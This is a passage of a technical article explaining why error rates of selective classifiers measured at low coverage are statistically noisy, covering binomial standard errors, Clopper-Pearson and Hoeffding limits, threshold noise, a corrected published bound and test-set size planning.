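# Statistical noise at low coverage: why selective classifiers become unreliable when few inputs are accepted

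## What a selective classifier does and how its errors are measured

A selective classifier is a machine-learning classifier combined with a rule that accepts some inputs and abstains on the others. It labels the inputs it accepts, and the rest usually go to a person or to a slower, more expensive system. Two numbers describe its performance: coverage, the fraction of inputs it accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those accepted inputs. A stricter rule normally lowers both, but it also leaves fewer cases from which to measure the error rate, so the measurement gets noisier as the measured error rate falls.

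In this example, a classifier labels 1,000 test photographs whose true labels are known. It also gives each predicted label a score, which ranks the images for acceptance. In a neural network, the usual score is the largest output of the final "softmax" layer, which has one positive output per class, all summing to one. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier accepts only images that score above it. The table gives invented results for three thresholds.

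| Threshold | Images accepted | Errors | Measured error rate | Error rate with one more error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0 | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The 20 images accepted at the strictest threshold are also among the 100 and the 1,000. If one of those 20 had been misclassified, all three error rates would have risen to the values in the last column, and the threshold of 0.99 would have looked worse than 0.95.

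### Origins, and why users accept so little

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read imperfectly printed characters and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the two rates. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, point out that this analysis assumes a designer who knows the underlying probabilities exactly. They adopted the name "selective classification" for the field, called its central problem the risk-coverage trade-off, and studied what error and coverage a learner can guarantee from a finite sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach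 to deep networks by putting a threshold on the score of an already trained network. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, then trained the classifier and the acceptance rule together.

Early studies measured errors only at high coverage. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed handwriting readers that more than 25 organisations had entered in a test for a US census conference. The analysis covered rejection rates from zero to 15%. The digit test had 58,646 items, so even at a 15% rejection rate a system accepted nearly 50,000 digits.

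Users who need very few errors and can accept few answers are interested in much lower coverage. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model handles the cases where it is likely to be right and a human expert takes the others. In cervical screening, most slides are negative, and the specialist's time is best spent on the few that are not. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) notes that misidentifying a molecule from its mass spectrum can delay the diagnosis of a metabolic disease or mislead a regulator about chemical contamination. A newer use is the automated checking of scientific claims. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes language models that abstain when the evidence for a claim is insufficient.

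How far coverage has to fall to reach a low error rate depends on how accurate the classifier is at full coverage. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 6.79% when it answered everything and 0.32% at 70% coverage, where it accepted 7,000 of the 10,000 test images and got about 22 wrong. The molecule problem is far harder. The best model that Jürgens and colleagues tested ranked the correct molecule first for only 17% of the test spectra, so a user who wants a low error rate must reject most of the spectra.

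### Coverage and selective risk in symbols

Write f for the classifier, s for the score and t for the threshold, and let (X, Y) be an input and its true label, drawn at random from the population on which the classifier will work. Then

- coverage: c(t) = P( s(X) > t )
- selective risk: R(t) = P( f(X) ≠ Y and s(X) > t ) / P( s(X) > t )

These are El-Yaniv and Wiener's definitions for the simplest case, in which every error counts equally and the classifier accepts inputs by applying a threshold to a score. In this case, selective risk is the probability of an error given that the classifier has accepted the input. Both quantities are properties of the population and can't be observed directly.

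What an evaluator has is a sample of n labelled inputs. The accepted set is the part of the sample with scores above t. If it holds m inputs and the classifier gets e of them wrong, then

- measured coverage: ĉ(t) = m / n
- measured selective risk: R̂(t) = (e / n) / (m / n) = e / m

The sample size n cancels, so measured selective risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate on the accepted set, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) observes. A test that accepts 20 of 1,000 images therefore measures error on 20 images. The other 980 help establish the coverage, but their labels don't affect the measured risk.

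The ratio also explains the jump in the first table. One error always adds 1/1,000 to the numerator. At full coverage the denominator is 1, so the error raises the ratio by 0.1 percentage points. At 2% coverage the denominator is 0.02, so the same error raises it by 5 percentage points, fifty times as much.

If the classifier accepts no inputs, selective risk is 0/0, which is undefined, so recording it as zero would be a mistake. Abdaljalil and colleagues therefore define the population quantity only for positive coverage, and the sample quantity only when the classifier has answered at least one input. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that a classifier can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every input. Treating the risk as zero does no harm in their theory, because they also require a guaranteed coverage, but in an evaluation script it would give a perfect result to a classifier that never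 answers. A limit R ≤ r can be written without division as "the share of inputs both accepted and wrong is at most r times the coverage". *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses this form, but again only for positive coverage, since at zero coverage the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0 and gives no information about errors.

A selective classifier can reject every input in a sample even if its threshold isn't absurdly strict. If the true coverage is one in a thousand, the classifier will accept none of a random sample of 1,000 images about 37% of the time. The population risk is still defined in that case, but the sample can't be used to estimate it.

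### A risk-coverage curve from ten predictions

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. You can draw one from a sample by sorting the predictions from highest to lowest score and computing the error rate of the first, then of the first two, and so on. With N predictions and no tied scores, the i-th point has coverage i/N and uses the i predictions with the highest scores, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) sets out. Predictions with equal scores have to be accepted together, since no threshold can separate them. The table below shows the calculation for ten predictions, of which the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong. The last column repeats it with the top prediction wrong as well.

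| Accepted | Coverage | Newest prediction | Errors so far | Selective risk | Selective risk if the top prediction is also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | right | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | right | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | right | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 40% | right | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | wrong | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 60% | right | 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 7 | 70% | right | 1 | 14% | 29% |
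| 8 | 80% | wrong | 2 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 90% | right | 2 | 22% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | wrong | 3 | 30% | 40% |

The extra error is in the top prediction, which belongs to every accepted set, so it affects every point on the curve. It raises the risk at k accepted predictions by 1/k, which is 100 percentage points at the left end and 10 at the right. An extra error in ninth place would have raised the risk only at the last two points, by about 10 percentage points each.

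As coverage rises from 50% to 70%, the measured risk falls, although accepting more inputs should raise it. A score that ranks inputs badly can cause such a dip, but so can chance, and ten predictions are too few to tell which did.

A real curve can depend on a single case in the same way. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared one network with an average of two networks on 917 cell images. The single network made 31 errors and the pair made 25, but the single network's first error appeared at 18.3% coverage and the pair's at 72.8%, or after roughly 168 and 668 images. This fourfold gap is weak evidence of a difference in usable coverage, because each figure depends on where one image, the highest-scoring mistake, falls in the ranking. The curves also pool five rounds of testing in which separately trained networks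 produced the scores, so a score of 0.98 may not mean the same thing in every round. The area under the pair's curve was smaller in all five rounds, which is better evidence that the pair ranks its errors lower, though the rounds shared much of their training data.

### Four uses of data

An unbiased measurement requires inputs that were not used to build the classifier or choose the threshold. Evaluators therefore split their data into separate sets for building the classifier, choosing the threshold, and measuring errors.

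The training set is used to fit the classifier's internal parameters. The validation set is labelled data used to choose a model, its settings and often the threshold. A calibration set is labelled data kept separate to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. The test set is used only once, after all choices have been made, to measure how well the final classifier performs.

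Jürgens and colleagues used all four. They trained on 194,119 spectra and used 19,429 validation spectra to choose among versions of each model. They then split the remaining 17,556 in half, set the threshold on one half and reported coverage and error from the other. They used a separate calibration half because a threshold that merely meets the target error rate on held-out data may do so partly by chance, and can miss the target on new inputs. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv had similarly split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images outside the training set, using about 5,000 to set the threshold and 5,000 to check it.

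The names for these data sets vary from paper to paper. The 2017 paper calls the data that set its threshold a "training set". The Pap smear study uses its "calibration subset" to rescale the network's outputs so that they behave more like probabilities, not to set a threshold.

When coverage is low, using some of the labelled data to set the threshold can leave very few accepted inputs for measuring error. If an evaluator uses 500 of 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, a classifier with 2% coverage will accept about ten of the remaining 500.

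### Fixing a threshold or fixing a coverage

A user can set a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage within it, which Pugnana and colleagues call the bounded-improvement model. This suits a laboratory with a maximum tolerable error rate. In their bounded-abstention model, the user instead sets a minimum coverage and seeks the lowest risk, as an office might if its staff can review only so many rejected cases a day.

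A deployed classifier needs a threshold to compare scores with, and for any fixed threshold the coverage varies from sample to sample. Suppose a threshold of 0.99 has a true coverage of 2%. In repeated samples of 1,000 images, the classifier will usually accept between 12 and 29. Both the number of errors and the number of accepted images it is divided by are therefore uncertain.

The alternative is to fix the coverage and let the threshold follow. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) defines the population threshold for a given coverage level as the score that exactly that fraction of all inputs reaches. An evaluator has to estimate this threshold from data, and the estimate depends on which data are used. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a softmax threshold on CIFAR-10 training images for 75% coverage, the classifier accepted only 64.16% of the test images,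 probably because a network gives higher scores to images it was trained on, which made the threshold too high for new ones. SelectiveNet, which learns its own acceptance rule, accepted too many test images, at 80.17%.

Their remedy was to set the threshold using a separate sample. For 75% coverage, the threshold is the score that a quarter of the sample falls below. The sample needs no labels, because coverage does not depend on whether the answers are right. They also give a bound on how far coverage can still be from its target, ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ), where n is the number of inputs in the sample and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 5,000 inputs and a confidence level of 95%, ε is 1.9 percentage points. This is small relative to a target of 75% but nearly as large as a target of 2%, although the bound is very loose at 2% and the typical miss there would be a few tenths of a point.

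The curve in the previous example fixes coverage in an even simpler way, by ranking the test inputs by score and accepting the top k. A deployed classifier that receives its inputs one at a time cannot do this, because it does not know what the later scores will be. But ranking is useful for comparing classifiers, whose scores may be on different scales. A threshold of 0.99 might accept 20 images for one classifier and 300 for another, whereas at equal coverage both accept the same number. Even then, two classifiers at 2% coverage could each accept 20 of the 1,000 images and have hardly any in common.

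## What probability theory says about error rates from few accepted inputs

Suppose an evaluator fixes a threshold before looking at any test labels, and the test inputs are independent random draws from the population. Each accepted input is then an independent draw from the part of the population that scores above the threshold, and the classifier gets it wrong with probability r, the true selective risk. Some accepted inputs are harder than others, but this makes no difference, because r already averages over the easy and the hard ones. Counting errors among m accepted inputs is therefore like counting heads in m tosses of a biased coin, and the count e follows a binomial distribution:

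- P(e = k) = [ m! / ( k! (m − k)! ) ] · r^k · (1 − r)^(m − k)

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers with controlled error rates, bases its guarantees on this result. The other facts about noise at low coverage also follow from it, including how much a measured error rate usually differs from the true rate and what we can conclude from a run of correct answers.

Accepting the k top-ranked inputs differs slightly from using a fixed threshold, because the threshold then depends on the sample. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which deals with programs that check the reasoning of language models, covers this case. If no scores are tied, the k − 1 inputs above the k-th have a binomial error count with error probability r, the selective risk at a threshold equal to the k-th score. The k-th input is exactly on the threshold, so its chance of error may differ from the average above it.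 If that chance is higher, as one would expect, including the input can only raise the error count, and an upper limit on the risk stays valid. The noise in the 20 top-ranked images is therefore practically the same as in 20 images above a fixed threshold.

The result fails if an evaluator picked the threshold because few errors lay above it. Searching for a threshold this way requires stricter limits. The result also fails when the inputs are not independent. For example, 20 accepted images that form ten pairs of near-duplicates carry about as much information as ten images.

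### The standard error, in points and relative to the risk

One accepted input contributes a variance of r(1 − r), and averaging over m independent inputs divides this by m. The square root is the standard error of measured selective risk, roughly its typical distance from the true value:

- SE = √( r(1 − r) / m ) ≈ √( r(1 − r) / (cn) )

The approximation replaces m, the number of accepted inputs, with its average, which is the coverage c times the test size n. If the error rate r on accepted inputs stayed the same, reducing coverage from 100% to 1% would multiply the standard error by ten.

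If the score is useful, r and r(1 − r) both fall as coverage falls, so the standard error in percentage points may grow only a little. The standard error as a fraction of the risk grows much faster. The table assumes plausible true risks for the three accepted sets in the earlier photograph example.

| Images accepted | Assumed true risk | Expected errors | Standard error | Standard error as a share of the risk |
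|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 1.4 points | 70% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1.6 points | 315% |

The last column is the standard error divided by the risk, √( (1 − r) / (rm) ), which for small r is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of errors. With 100 expected errors, the standard error is about 10% of the risk, and with one expected error it is as large as the risk itself. Users of selective classifiers usually care about this relative figure because they want to know whether a stricter threshold has halved the error rate. A standard error of 1.6 percentage points is too large to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

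With 20 accepted inputs, the measured risk moves in steps of 5 percentage points, so no sample can give a measured risk of 2%. If the true risk is 2%, about 67% of samples will contain no errors, 27% will contain one and 5% will contain two. The measured risk is still right on average, because the many results of 0% are balanced by fewer results of 5% or more. A single test at this coverage will therefore usually make the classifier look better than it is.

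### Why the usual interval fails near zero errors

Evaluators often calculate a 95% interval by treating the measured risk R̂ as normally distributed and using it in place of the unknown r in the standard error, which gives R̂ ± 1.96 √( R̂(1 − R̂) / m ). For 80 errors in 1,000 images, the interval is a sensible 6.3% to 9.7%. For 2 errors in 100, it is −0.7% to 4.7%, and the negative lower end is a sign that the normal curve no longer fits. For 0 errors in 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

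That last interval implies with certainty that the classifier never errs, from only 20 images. If the true risk is 2%, two thirds of samples of this size will produce this interval, and the supposed 95% interval will contain the true risk only about a third of the time.

Medical researchers faced the same problem with complications that had not yet occurred in a trial. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) trace the discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who stressed that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero. The paper also cites Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), who warned emergency physicians that normal approximations can fail for rare events and recommended exact binomial intervals.

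### Clopper-Pearson limits and the rule of three

Clopper and Pearson published the exact method in 1934. It works backwards from the data: for each possible true risk, compute the probability of seeing as few errors as the test did, and rule out the risks that make this probability too small. The one-sided upper limit U is the point where the probability reaches a chosen failure level δ, such as 5%:

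- P( Bin(m, U) ≤ e ) = δ, for e < m

Here Bin(m, U) is a binomial count with m cases and error probability U. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of when selective classifiers can obtain guarantees, describes U as the largest error rate consistent with the errors observed. If the classifier gets every accepted input wrong, U is 100%. *ShiftGuard* also sets U to 100% when the classifier accepts nothing, which is a sound way to handle an observed error rate of 0/0, which is undefined.

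With no errors the equation has a simple solution. The probability that m inputs in a row are all correct is (1 − U)^m, and setting this equal to δ gives

- U = 1 − δ^(1/m)

For small U this is close to −ln(δ)/m, as Colombi and colleagues note. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/m, which is known as the "rule of three". The rule is conservative because 3/m is always slightly higher than the exact limit.

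| Accepted inputs, all correct | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |

A measured risk of 0% is therefore compatible with a different range of true risks in each row. A classifier that is wrong on one in eight accepted inputs would still get 20 in a row right about 7% of the time, so 20 correct answers are not enough to rule out that error rate at this confidence level. If the 20 images are ten pairs of near-duplicates, the limit for ten independent images, 26%, is more appropriate.

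In the earlier photograph example, the measured risks at the three thresholds were 8.0%, 2.0% and 0.0%. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 9.6%, 6.2% and 13.9%. The strictest threshold has the lowest measured risk but the highest upper limit. It may well be the safest of the three in use, but the 20 images accepted at that threshold are too few to show it.

For error counts above zero, software usually computes U as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters e + 1 and m − e, a formula given in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026). The paper also states that the limit is at or above the true risk with probability exactly 1 − δ, which is wrong. Error counts are whole numbers, so the probability can't equal 1 − δ at every value of r, and the actual guarantee is "at least 1 − δ". For example, with 20 accepted inputs and a true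 risk of 2%, even a sample with no errors gives a limit of 13.9%, so the limit is always above the true risk. The method is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation.

The limit applies to the population risk, so the error rate in the next batch of 20 images may still exceed U by chance.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the case for moderate coverage

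Abdaljalil and colleagues, whose language models abstain on scientific claims, use a different bound. For a fixed threshold, and given that the system has answered m inputs, they show that

- P( |R̂ − r| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

This is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent values between 0 and 1. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a distance from the true risk, and the measured risk falls within that distance in at least 95% of samples. The distance is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 answered inputs, 13.6 for 100 and 30 for 20. They conclude that estimates of selective risk become unstable at very low coverage and give this as a reason to evaluate systems at moderate coverage. Their tables report the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

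Hoeffding's bound is much looser than the Clopper-Pearson limit when errors are rare. For 2 errors in 100 accepted inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 15.6% on the true risk, while the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to hold for every r, including 50%, where the variance of a single case reaches its maximum of 0.25. At a risk of 1% the variance is only about 0.01, but the bound doesn't get any tighter.

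*The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the fact that a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is never looser than the corresponding Hoeffding limit. How much tighter it is depends on the number of accepted inputs. With no errors and 95% confidence, the one-sided Hoeffding limits for 20, 100 and 1,000 accepted inputs are 27.4%, 12.2% and 3.9%, or about 2, 4 and 13 times the Clopper-Pearson limits. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* gives a factor of roughly two when the measured risk is small, which matches only the 20-input case.

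The choice of bound matters little for the systems that Abdaljalil and colleagues tested. At 80% coverage, those systems were still wrong on 46% to 66% of the biomedical questions they answered and on about half of the scientific claims. At error rates this close to 50%, Hoeffding's margin is only about 40% wider than the margin from a normal approximation. The choice matters more for a classifier meant to be wrong once in a hundred answers, where the exact limit is the one to report.

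Their conclusion holds under either bound, since 20 correct answers still leave an upper limit of nearly 14% on the error rate. But their proposition depends on the number of answers, not on coverage. Two per cent of the 58,646 digits that Geist and Wilkinson analysed is over 1,100, more than a test set of 1,000 inputs provides even at full coverage. So moderate coverage is a reasonable default for a small test set, but a large one can support measurements at much lower coverage.

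They also prove a result that lets an evaluator use data from higher coverage to bound the risk at lower coverage. Suppose that, for any two thresholds, the classifier is wrong at least as often on inputs that score between them as on inputs that score above the higher one. Then raising the threshold can't increase the true selective risk. In the photograph example, the 6.2% limit for the 100 accepted images would therefore also hold for the 20 with the highest scores, a much lower limit than the 13.9% those 20 support on their own. But the assumption rules out a cluster of mistakes at the very top of the ranking, which a cautious user would most want to detect, and 20 images are too few to check whether it holds.

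### Noise in the threshold

So far the threshold has been fixed. When an evaluator estimates it from v validation inputs to reach a target coverage c, the estimate adds noise of its own. The realised coverage, meaning the fraction of the population above that threshold, differs from the target with a standard deviation of about

- √( c(1 − c) / v )

With 1,000 validation inputs and a target coverage of 75%, the standard deviation of realised coverage is 1.4 percentage points, or 2% of the target. For a target of 1%, it is only 0.31 points, but that is 31% of the target. About ten validation inputs then lie above the threshold, and their exact scores determine where it falls. In 95% of repetitions, the realised coverage will be between roughly 0.5% and 1.7%, so one evaluator may accept three times as many inputs as another who followed the same procedure.

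Noise in the threshold also affects the test results. If an evaluator applied a perfectly placed 1% threshold to 1,000 test images, the number accepted would average 10 with a standard deviation of 3.1. Uncertainty in the threshold doubles the variance of that number and raises the standard deviation to 4.4, so some evaluators will measure selective risk on four images and others on eighteen. The true risk also changes with the threshold, because a different threshold defines a different accepted population. This change is larger where the risk-coverage curve is steeper.

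Rabanser and Papernot derive an expression of the same size in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* and list threshold noise among the minor causes of poor results. That is fair at the coverages most studies report, but at 1% coverage the threshold noise produces an error of 31%, which is hard to call minor. This error is easy to reduce, since scoring 100,000 unlabelled inputs instead of 1,000 would bring it down to 3%. Reducing the noise in the error rate itself requires more labelled inputs that the classifier accepts.

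### A published bound that leaves out coverage

The main theoretical result of Rabanser and Papernot compares a selective classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy at full coverage but accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If a classifier is right on 920 of 1,000 images, the ideal version makes no errors until coverage passes 92%. The difference in accuracy between the ideal and the real classifier at coverage c is the selective-classification gap. For two classes, they bound the gap measured on n test inputs by a sum of four terms, with probability at least 1 − δ:

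- measured gap at c ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking error + C √( log(1/δ) / n )

C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The last term allows for statistical noise and doesn't depend on the coverage c. Taken literally, this would mean that an error rate measured at 1% coverage is as precise as one measured at full coverage, which contradicts the binomial standard error.

The error is in one step of the proof. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser's doctoral thesis, contains the same theorem with the same term, and derives the term by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each average in the decomposition. The proof uses the inequality with n in the denominator, which is correct for an average over n inputs, but these averages cover only the roughly cn accepted inputs.

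The bound can fail when only one input is accepted. Suppose 5% of a task's labels are wrong at random, and a classifier has the lowest possible error rate, 5% on every kind of input. Label noise then explains the whole 5-point gap, and the terms for model limits and ranking are zero. If the classifier accepts only the highest-scoring of n test inputs, coverage is 1/n and the measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%. It is 0% with probability 5%, and the measured gap is then 100 points.

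Under the theorem with δ = 1%, the measured gap would stay below 5 points plus C √(4.6/n) in at least 99% of samples. With C = 1 and n = 10,000, that bound is 7.1 points, yet a gap of 100 points occurs in one sample out of twenty. The theorem also fails with a larger C, because C has to be the same for every n. A large enough test set therefore makes the term as small as one likes, while the chance of a 100-point gap remains 5%.

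The repair takes two steps. Given m accepted inputs, Hoeffding's inequality keeps the measured risk within √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ) of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The number accepted is itself random, but a standard Chernoff bound, which limits how far a binomial count can fall below its mean, shows that m is at least cn/2 except with probability e^(−cn/8). Combining the two gives

- |R̂ − r| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (cn) ), with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn/8)

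The statistical term should therefore be a constant times √( log(1/δ) / (cn) ), provided cn is large enough for the classifier to accept a reasonable number of inputs. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) controls the accepted count in a similar way, and the minimum sample size it requires is inversely proportional to the smallest coverage it considers.

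*The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* uses Vapnik's relative-deviation inequalities, which lead to the same dependence on coverage. They apply to many acceptance rules at once and bound the gap between an event's probability p and its measured frequency by ε√p + ε², where ε shrinks roughly as 1/√n. An input is both accepted and misclassified with probability cr, so the leading term for that event is ε√(cr). Dividing by c to get selective risk turns this term into ε√(r/c). The bound on the share of all inputs that are accepted and misclassified therefore has a term of order 1/√n, which dividing by coverage magnifies. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this bound also tightens when r is small.

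The correction multiplies the published term by 1/√c, which is about 1.1 at 80% coverage, 7 at 2% and 10 at 1%. Omitting it therefore makes little difference at the coverage levels where most studies report results. The other three terms don't change, because they describe the population and don't depend on the size of the test set.

### Telling noise from the other causes of error

Those three terms matter because a disappointing error rate at low coverage may have causes unrelated to sample size. Label noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs, for instance because a photograph is ambiguous. Model limits are the extra errors a classifier makes because it is too simple to learn the task. Ranking error arises when the score places wrong predictions above right ones. Rabanser and Papernot also allow for distribution shift, where the inputs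 in use differ from those in training, and for flaws in training and implementation.

Their experiments varied several of these causes one at a time. Larger networks had smaller gaps than a simple one on photographs of everyday objects and of cars. Rescaling the scores to behave more like probabilities left the gap largely unchanged, because it hardly changed the order in which the classifier accepts inputs. Averaging five separately trained networks does change the order, and it reduced the gap most. The gap widened as the researchers distorted the test images more heavily.

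More test data would shrink statistical noise towards zero, but it would only give more precise measurements of these other problems, without fixing them. Noise can also make a classifier look better than it is. At a true risk of 2%, two thirds of 20-image samples show no errors. Distribution shift is the hardest problem to detect from a test, because a thousand correct answers on inputs from one hospital give a tight limit on the error rate there but no guarantee for another hospital.

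The binomial distribution gives a rough check on whether noise alone could explain an error count. Suppose a team expects a risk of 2% and finds one error among 20 accepted images. A third of such samples would contain at least one error, so the result is no reason to change the score or retrain the network. But fewer than 1% would contain three or more, and finding three would put the one-sided 95% lower limit on the true risk at 4.2%. The team would then have good reason to look for mislabelled images, a bad ranking or a change in the inputs, though the count alone wouldn't show which was responsible.

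## How many test inputs a measurement or a comparison needs

An evaluator can also choose the precision a measurement needs, solve the error formulas for the number of accepted inputs m, and divide by the coverage c to get the number of test inputs, n = m/c. Medical researchers plan diagnostic studies in the same way. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives a formula for measuring sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that a test detects. The formula divides by the prevalence of the disease, because only diseased patients count toward sensitivity. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 138 diseased patients, or 692 patients in total if 20% have the disease.

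The rules below again assume that the test inputs are independent and the threshold is fixed in advance. They also require a rough value for the coverage, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs.

### Measuring one error rate

To measure a true risk of about r to within a margin E at 95% confidence, the number of accepted inputs must be

- m = 1.96² · r(1 − r) / E²

For a risk of 2% and a margin of 1 percentage point, m is 753. At 5% coverage that means about 15,000 test inputs.

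The formula uses a normal approximation, which Monti and colleagues consider reasonable when there are more than five right predictions and more than five wrong ones. The 15 expected errors here meet that condition, but the approximation is still rough. If the test finds exactly 15 errors in 753 accepted inputs, the exact interval runs from 1.1% to 3.3%, so its upper end is 1.3 points above the measured rate instead of 1. Lowering the exact upper limit to 3% takes about 1,150 accepted inputs.

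For small risks, it is easier to set the margin as a fraction k of the risk. The test set must then be large enough to produce about 3.84/k² expected errors among the accepted inputs. Estimating the risk to within half its value takes about 15 errors, and estimating it to within a tenth takes 384. At a true risk of 0.5%, a classifier is expected to make 15 errors in about 3,000 accepted inputs, which requires about 61,000 test inputs at 5% coverage.

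Dividing the target number of accepted inputs by coverage gives a test set that reaches the target only on average. To be 95% sure of getting at least 753 accepted inputs at 5% coverage, an evaluator needs about 16,000 test inputs, 6% more than this division gives. Smaller targets need a proportionally larger margin, about a quarter more for the same confidence of getting at least 59 accepted inputs.

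### Planning to see no errors

A test that finds no errors can support an upper limit on the error rate with fewer inputs. At 95% confidence, the exact zero-error limit requires 59 accepted inputs for an upper limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

| Goal | Accepted inputs | Test inputs at 50% coverage | At 10% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 2%, to within 1 point | 753 | 1,506 | 7,530 | 15,060 | 75,300 |
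| No errors, upper limit 5% | 59 | 118 | 590 | 1,180 | 5,900 |
| No errors, upper limit 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,990 | 5,980 | 29,900 |
| No errors, upper limit 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,950 | 59,900 | 299,500 |

A good classifier will often fail a zero-error plan. A classifier with a true risk of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 accepted inputs right. The evaluator can allow for some errors by testing more inputs. The upper limit stays at 1% with one error in 473 accepted inputs, two in 628 or three in 773. To give this classifier an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 1,950 accepted inputs and must allow up to 12 errors. The evaluator has to choose the number of inputs in advance, because adding more until the limit falls below 1% gives a bad classifier repeated chances to pass.

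A user may also want the limit to hold for several groups at once, such as ten classes of image. For M categories, Colombi and colleagues correct the rule of three to ln(M/δ)/m. For ten classes and a 1% limit, this raises the requirement from about 300 accepted inputs to about 530 in each class, or 5,300 in all. Colombi and colleagues warn against correcting only for the categories with no observed events, because the correction would then depend on the data.

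### Comparing classifiers on separate samples

Suppose one selective classifier has a true risk of 2% and another 1%, and each gets its own independent sample. The evaluator wants a test that wrongly reports a difference between equally good classifiers only 5% of the time, and that has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of accepted inputs each classifier needs is

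- m = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂) ] / (r₁ − r₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 2,316 accepted inputs each, or about 46,000 test inputs each at 5% coverage. Smaller differences quickly become very expensive, because the difference appears squared in the denominator. Telling 2% from 1.5% takes about 10,800 accepted inputs each.

Test sets designed for full coverage are far too small to measure or compare risk at low coverage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that 969 independent questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two language models under plausible assumptions, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. At 5% coverage, a selective classifier accepts about 50 of those 1,000. Even if all 50 answers are right, the upper limit on its risk is 5.8%.

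Each classifier needs more accepted inputs when more than two are compared. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant. For nine selective classifiers, dividing the 5% significance level equally among the 36 pairs would roughly double the number of accepted inputs each one needs, from 2,316 to about 4,800.

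### Comparing two scores on the same test set

Comparing two methods usually needs far fewer test inputs when both run on the same inputs. The simplest case is one base classifier with two scores, A and B, that rank its predictions differently. In an invented example, each score accepts 1,000 inputs, 900 of them in common.

| Accepted by | Inputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 900 | 6 |
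| Score A only | 100 | 4 |
| Score B only | 100 | 14 |

Measured selective risk is 10/1,000, or 1.0%, with score A and 20/1,000, or 2.0%, with score B. Six of the errors in each count are on inputs that both scores accept. The base classifier gives an input the same label whichever score accepts it, so these six errors cancel when we subtract one risk from the other. The difference comes entirely from the 18 unshared errors, 4 with score A and 14 with score B, and equals (14 − 4)/1,000, or 1 percentage point.

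If the two scores were equally good, each unshared error would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses this fact. With a unshared errors on one side and b on the other, its exact two-sided p-value is

- p = 2 · P( Bin(a + b, ½) ≤ min(a, b) ), or 1 if this exceeds 1

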